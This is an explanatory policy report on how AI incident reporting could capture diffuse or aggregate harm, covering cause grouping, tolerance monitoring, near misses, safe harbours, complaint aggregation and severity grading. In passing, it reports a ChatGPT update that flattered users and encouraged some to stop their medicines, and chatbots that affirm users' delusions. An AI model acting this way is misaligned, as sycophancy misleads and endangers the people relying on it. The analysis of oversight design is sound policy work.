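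## Which changes would capture more harm, and what would they cost?

Reformers have proposed fixes for each of the four points at which harm goes unrecorded in incident reports. No single proposal works at all four, and each would burden companies, regulators or users.

### Grouping incidents by cause

Grouping changes the counting unit by having a regulator grade incidents together if they share a root cause. European rules already require financial companies to do this with recurring IT failures. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same cause. Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes through many separate products.

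Suppose a pharmacy chain and a health insurer build advice services on the same model, and both services recommend the wrong dose of a painkiller to some customers. The developer updates the model in March, but both services keep making the error. A regulator that groups reports by cause would have four small clusters if it defines a cause as one product running one version of the model, but one large cluster if it defines a cause as the underlying model. A definition can also be too wide. A cluster for "chatbots that flatter their users" would cover most of the industry and never close.

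Companies would have a reason to prefer narrow causes. Wei and Heim report that when it was unclear which documents about safety defects American carmakers had to give their regulator, the carmakers denied that there were defects or that the defects affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles over the problems it had disputed.

The regulator could do the grouping itself, but only for incidents reported to it, and most small ones fall below the reporting threshold. A financial company avoids this problem by searching its own records every month. Searching across AI developers would require access to many companies' records in a common format. Researchers at CSET proposed such a format in 2024. Wei and Heim describe the proposal as a "federated" system in which government agencies, companies and non-profit groups would all follow one reporting standard. Gomez and colleagues point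 to a similar framework that cybersecurity analysts already share, MITRE ATT&CK, which helps them combine minor observations into a picture of one large campaign.

### Watching for abnormal change

Grouping is little use for a standing condition, which has no separate incidents to group. Gomez and colleagues propose "tolerance-based monitoring" instead, in three steps:

1. Agree on categories. OpenAI counts users with signs of psychosis or mania, while Anthropic counts conversations with disempowerment potential. The two overlap, but nobody can add them up or compare them.
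2. Measure continuously. Developers have so far published one-off studies.
3. Set a tolerance, and require a report when harm spikes above its baseline, rises steadily over a fixed period or crosses a set level.

The steps address the missing category, then the counting unit, then the reporting threshold. The order matters because a threshold is useless without data to compare against it.

The idea of setting a threshold for aggregate harm comes from finance. Financial companies compare their fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a tolerance. The Bank of England also makes firms state the point at which a disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. If a baseline is drawn from past data, the existing level of harm counts as normal, however bad it is. Setting a limit on tolerable harm avoids this problem, but someone has to decide how many chatbot-related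 crises a society should accept.

Developers who set their own baselines may miss slow growth, even without meaning to. Suppose harmful conversations on a chatbot increase by 1% a week, and the developer must report any rise of 20% or more. If it compares each week with the one 13 weeks earlier, it will always find a rise of about 14% and never report, even though the number of harmful conversations will be 68% higher after a year. If it compares each week with a fixed starting point, it will report after 19 weeks. A regulator should therefore fix the starting point and ask for the total as well as the rate.

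Continuous measurement also means that software is always reading private conversations. When a developer improves that software, it will detect more harm, which looks like a spike in harm itself. Running the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks would distinguish better detection from a real increase, at some expense.

### Regular reports from developers

Tolerances need figures, which developers could supply in regular reports like those that drug companies file. Such reports do not depend on any incident meeting the reporting threshold, and they can include totals that no single incident record contains.

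Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and its code of practice both require companies to collect data on their systems after release, but neither specifies how to analyse it. A regulator could specify precisely worded questions, like the one the researchers used for self-harm conversations, so that every developer counted the same harm against the same kind of exposure. In the researchers' survey of 44 risk and safety professionals, 80% said they would apply the method themselves. Most respondents had already taken part in the researchers' consultations, so they were probably sympathetic.

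Developers already have much of what they need to detect more harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen conversations as they happen, slower checks on flagged conversations, and periodic reviews of logs. But in a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, which software can probably detect more easily than a user's growing isolation. A report based only on automated counts could therefore miss such harms and falsely reassure readers.

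A company might also choose measures that make its product look safe. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary briefings, which can be "informal, ongoing, and shaped by mutual agreement". Such briefings suit early warnings about new capabilities, but not statistics that a regulator wants to compare across companies and years, which need fixed definitions and someone to check a sample of the underlying records.

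### Near misses and wider triggers

The break-ins of 2026 exposed the weakness of reporting thresholds that require harm to have happened. Arnold and Llerena concluded from the Hugging Face breach that better information-sharing requirements are needed. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. The visa applications and the German wiki would have been much easier to bring under such a rule than under California's current law.

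Two of the brief's other recommendations are relevant to the causal cut-off. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and it would have to be easier to tell whose agent did what. An investigator cannot trace harm to a system that kept no logs or that nobody can identify. But logs hold users' private data, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names does not always protect the people in the logs.

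Including near misses could greatly increase the number of reports. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, a regulator that received 50 reports of harm a year could also receive 15,000 reports of near misses, most of them about events it could do nothing about.

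A short list of events that companies must always report would limit the number of reports. International health rules have such a list, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would restrict the list for AI to events that meet three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. A leak of a dangerous model's weights would probably qualify. Developers could summarise less serious near misses in their regular reports.

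Wider triggers also take time to define. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after passing a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. The new federal guidance on AI agents may have the same problem. According to Hoefer, it defines a near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, and developers could disagree about what was foreseeable. For now, such disagreements would matter little because reporting under the guidance is voluntary.

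Near-miss reporting rules would capture little aggregate harm, because a small loss, such as a customer losing $50 to a faulty payment system, is an actual harm rather than a near miss.

### Candour and legal risk

An honest incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer notes that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to a safety researcher. After California's lawsuit against OpenAI, a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to write as little as possible.

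GovAI recommends piloting "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. An earlier proposal from the think tank IAPS, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, also recommends protection from liability that arises from reporting. It adds a financial incentive by having developers pay money in advance and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith.

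A broad safe harbour for incident reports could let a company escape responsibility by reporting first. A narrower one would stop opponents from using the report itself in court, but let victims prove the same facts from other evidence. Companies would then have less reason to hide near misses, and people injured by an AI system would keep their claims.

### Learning and accountability need different systems

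Learning from failures and holding companies accountable call for opposite designs, as Wei and Heim's comparison of older industries shows.

| | For learning | For accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Usually a body that cannot punish | Usually a regulator |
| What people report | Near misses and flaws as well as harm | Mainly severe harm |
| Duty to report | Usually voluntary | Usually mandatory |
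| Reporter's identity | Often hidden, to encourage candour | Usually known when a company reports |

American aviation has separate systems for mandatory and voluntary reports. Airlines must report certain accidents to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Aviation workers can report safety problems to a programme run by the space agency NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The programme has received more than two million reports since 1975.

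The same design failed on the railways, where NASA runs a similar programme for the Federal Railroad Administration. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would do better. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data, and their industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other programmes. The voluntary federal channels for near misses may therefore attract few reports.

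Mandatory reporting has a better record where the duty is clear. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari that found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

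GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which neither kind of reporting provides by itself. One model from aviation is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate. It lets outside parties take part, and companies cooperate partly because this gives them access to what the investigators learn. The investigations after the Hugging Face breach were voluntary, and GovAI says their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

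### Reports from users and outsiders

Even honest developers often cannot see downstream harm. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from device to device. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would have no record of it, because the model would not be running on the developer's computers.

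In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) use this example to criticise New York's RAISE Act. They argue that reporting should cover the whole supply chain, including companies that build products on a model. They would also judge risk by a system's autonomy, tools and setting, because a threshold based on computing power overlooks small models that run powerful agents. These changes would require more companies to report, many of them too small to have a compliance department, so Matias and Zhang want the state to build infrastructure that makes reporting cheap. They also ask for strong rules on conflicts of interest, since the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

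Consumers rarely report problems to the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider and 26% told the manufacturer, but only 10% told a public authority. A government website for AI complaints would therefore miss most complaints. Companies would need to run their own complaint channels, as China already requires, and be obliged to tell the government what they learn.

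*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which informal complaints worked. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it had become absurdly agreeable. It encouraged some people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But the fault affected almost everyone and produced screenshots that were funny or shocking enough to spread. A fault that harmed only a smaller group, such as people with poor English, might never have become widely known.

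Dai and colleagues propose a permanent channel for each AI system where people could report bad experiences. An administrator would add up the reports over time and act if they formed a worrying pattern. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. This could solve the counting problem, because a complaint would add to the total even if it were not severe on its own. Public incident databases cannot do this, because they collect news events about all kinds of AI rather than many experiences of one system.

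Such a channel would attract many trivial complaints. It would also miss people who are content with what is harming them, such as a user who enjoys being told that their delusions are true.

### Finding patterns in complaints

Complaints alone do not show whether a system harms some groups more than others. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test for this, which compares a group's share of the complaints with its share of the system's users.

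Suppose women over 65 make up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but 17.5% of the people who complain. They are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. They might suffer more harm, or they might simply complain more readily. The test allows for this with an assumption about how much more readily they complain:

relative risk ≥ over-representation ÷ how much more readily the group complains

If these women are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average applicant to complain about the same amount of harm, they suffer that harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

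The calculation runs again after every new complaint, so it can raise an alarm early. Checking many groups many times would normally produce false alarms, so the test requires stronger evidence than a single check would. This keeps the chance of ever wrongly declaring any group over-represented below a chosen limit, which was 10% in the experiments.

Dai and colleagues first tried the test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 overlapping groups by age and sex. Depending on the settings, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between late February and 20 April 2021. It then flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 to 612 reports, in May or early June. Regulators authorised a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds only around 10 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. However,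 the researchers already knew which illness to look for. A regulator at the time would have needed other evidence to single out myocarditis.

The second experiment used records of about 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large American lenders in 2019. The harm was being refused a loan despite having healthy finances, measured by debt relative to income. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them in three ways and ran each simulation 100 times. These are the results for the version of the test they thought struck the best balance between speed and accuracy:

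| Who complains most | Complaints before an alarm, lower bar (1.2) | True relative risk | Complaints before an alarm, higher bar (1.8) | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Refused applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The bar is how over-represented a group must be for the test to flag it. The test usually found a group that really was worse off, even when the people with the weakest grounds for complaint complained most. But in one setting, a faster version flagged groups whose relative risk averaged only 1.05, which is hardly any extra harm.

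The results are encouraging, but the formal guarantee is weaker. When applicants with poor finances complained most, at least one group complained 2.7 times as readily as average for the same amount of harm. Dividing 1.8 by 2.7 gives 0.67, so reaching even the higher bar would not have proved that such a group suffered any extra harm. The researchers could check because they had every applicant's record, which a regulator collecting complaints would not have.

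The method suits lending and hiring, where a company knows who applied, but a chatbot company may not know its users' age or race. The method also takes longer to flag a small group than a large one with the same over-representation. It detects only unequal harm. If a companion chatbot made all its users a little lonelier, and they were all equally likely to complain, no group would be over-represented and the method would not flag the harm.

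### Changing the severity grade

Better grading could help where no single category captures a harm. For example, Grok's sexualised images scored 3 out of 5 in several categories, but Gomez and colleagues' procedure had no way to combine the scores.

Adding up the category scores is the simplest method, but it would rank the images above a fatal accident. The images' three scores of 3 total 9, while an accident with a 5 for physical harm and a 1 in two other categories totals 7. A gentler rule might raise the overall grade by one level when three categories reach 3, which would give the images a 4 and leave the accident at 5. Either rule can count one injury several times, since a single humiliating image may score for privacy, malicious content and civil rights.

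Gomez and colleagues point out that developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but do not use this information to grade incidents. Using it to adjust grades for vulnerable victims would bring the grading of sexual images of children closer to the law. It would also give companies a new reason to collect sensitive data, and someone would have to decide who counts as vulnerable and how much the grade should change.

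No formula can settle how many people's humiliation is as bad as one death. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that any severity scale involves such comparisons, and that easily counted harms fit thresholds better than diffuse ones. They offer their scale for legitimate decision-makers to debate. At a minimum, a record should keep the separate scores beside the combined grade so people who disagree with the weighting can apply their own.

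### The case for narrow categories

Some people think the existing categories are narrow for good reason. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves room for experiment because it bases its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. The field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so on this view a modest law should first gather the information later laws will need.

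Narrow categories are also easier to enforce, spare regulators many minor reports, and produce figures that can be compared over time. With a wider category such as emotional dependence, if reported cases doubled in a year, people might have become more dependent, or companies might have changed how they measure it. Wider categories may also lead companies to spend money on paperwork that they could have spent on fixing faults.

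Under this argument, diffuse harm still matters, but other instruments measure it better. Mengesha and colleagues partly agree, although they developed a method for extracting more information from incident data. They write that individual reports are inadequate once a harm is common enough to detect across a population, as with sexual deepfakes, or is too diffuse or private for people to report, as with conversations about self-harm. Measuring these harms requires prevalence surveys and data from companies instead.

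A survey can cover every company's products at once, which no developer can do from its own records. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions and 12% used them for emotional support. If researchers repeated such a survey every year and added questions about loneliness, they could track it as an ongoing condition without defining an incident. They would still need to compare similar people over time to learn whether AI companions caused it.

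Another model is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess at least once a year whether they create systemic risks, including risks to elections, children and mental well-being. The company must consider the whole service, so it cannot leave out a harm just because each instance is slight. Outside auditors check whether the company has met its duties, and approved researchers can request data. However, the company writes the assessment itself, and a chatbot is covered only if it counts as one of these services.

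For harms like loneliness and dependence, the opponents of wider reporting are largely right. Nobody can say when such a harm began, most victims will not report it, and a regulator would learn more from a good survey than from thousands of incident reports.

Their defence of the present thresholds is less convincing. The Reason Foundation values SB 53 for the information it should produce, but California officials read the law as not requiring a report on the Hugging Face breach. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. A threshold can also be precise without being high. European financial rules set thresholds in customers, hours and euros, and they apply to an outage that affects a tenth of a bank's customers.

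Surveys and yearly assessments are also poor at detecting a specific fault that nobody has noticed, because researchers cannot ask about a problem they don't know exists. Few of the 400,000 customers in the invented payment case would mention a missing $50 to an interviewer, and those who did might not know what had caused it. The company's records would show the fault, the number of customers affected and the $20 million total, and the company could give all of this to a regulator in a single incident report.
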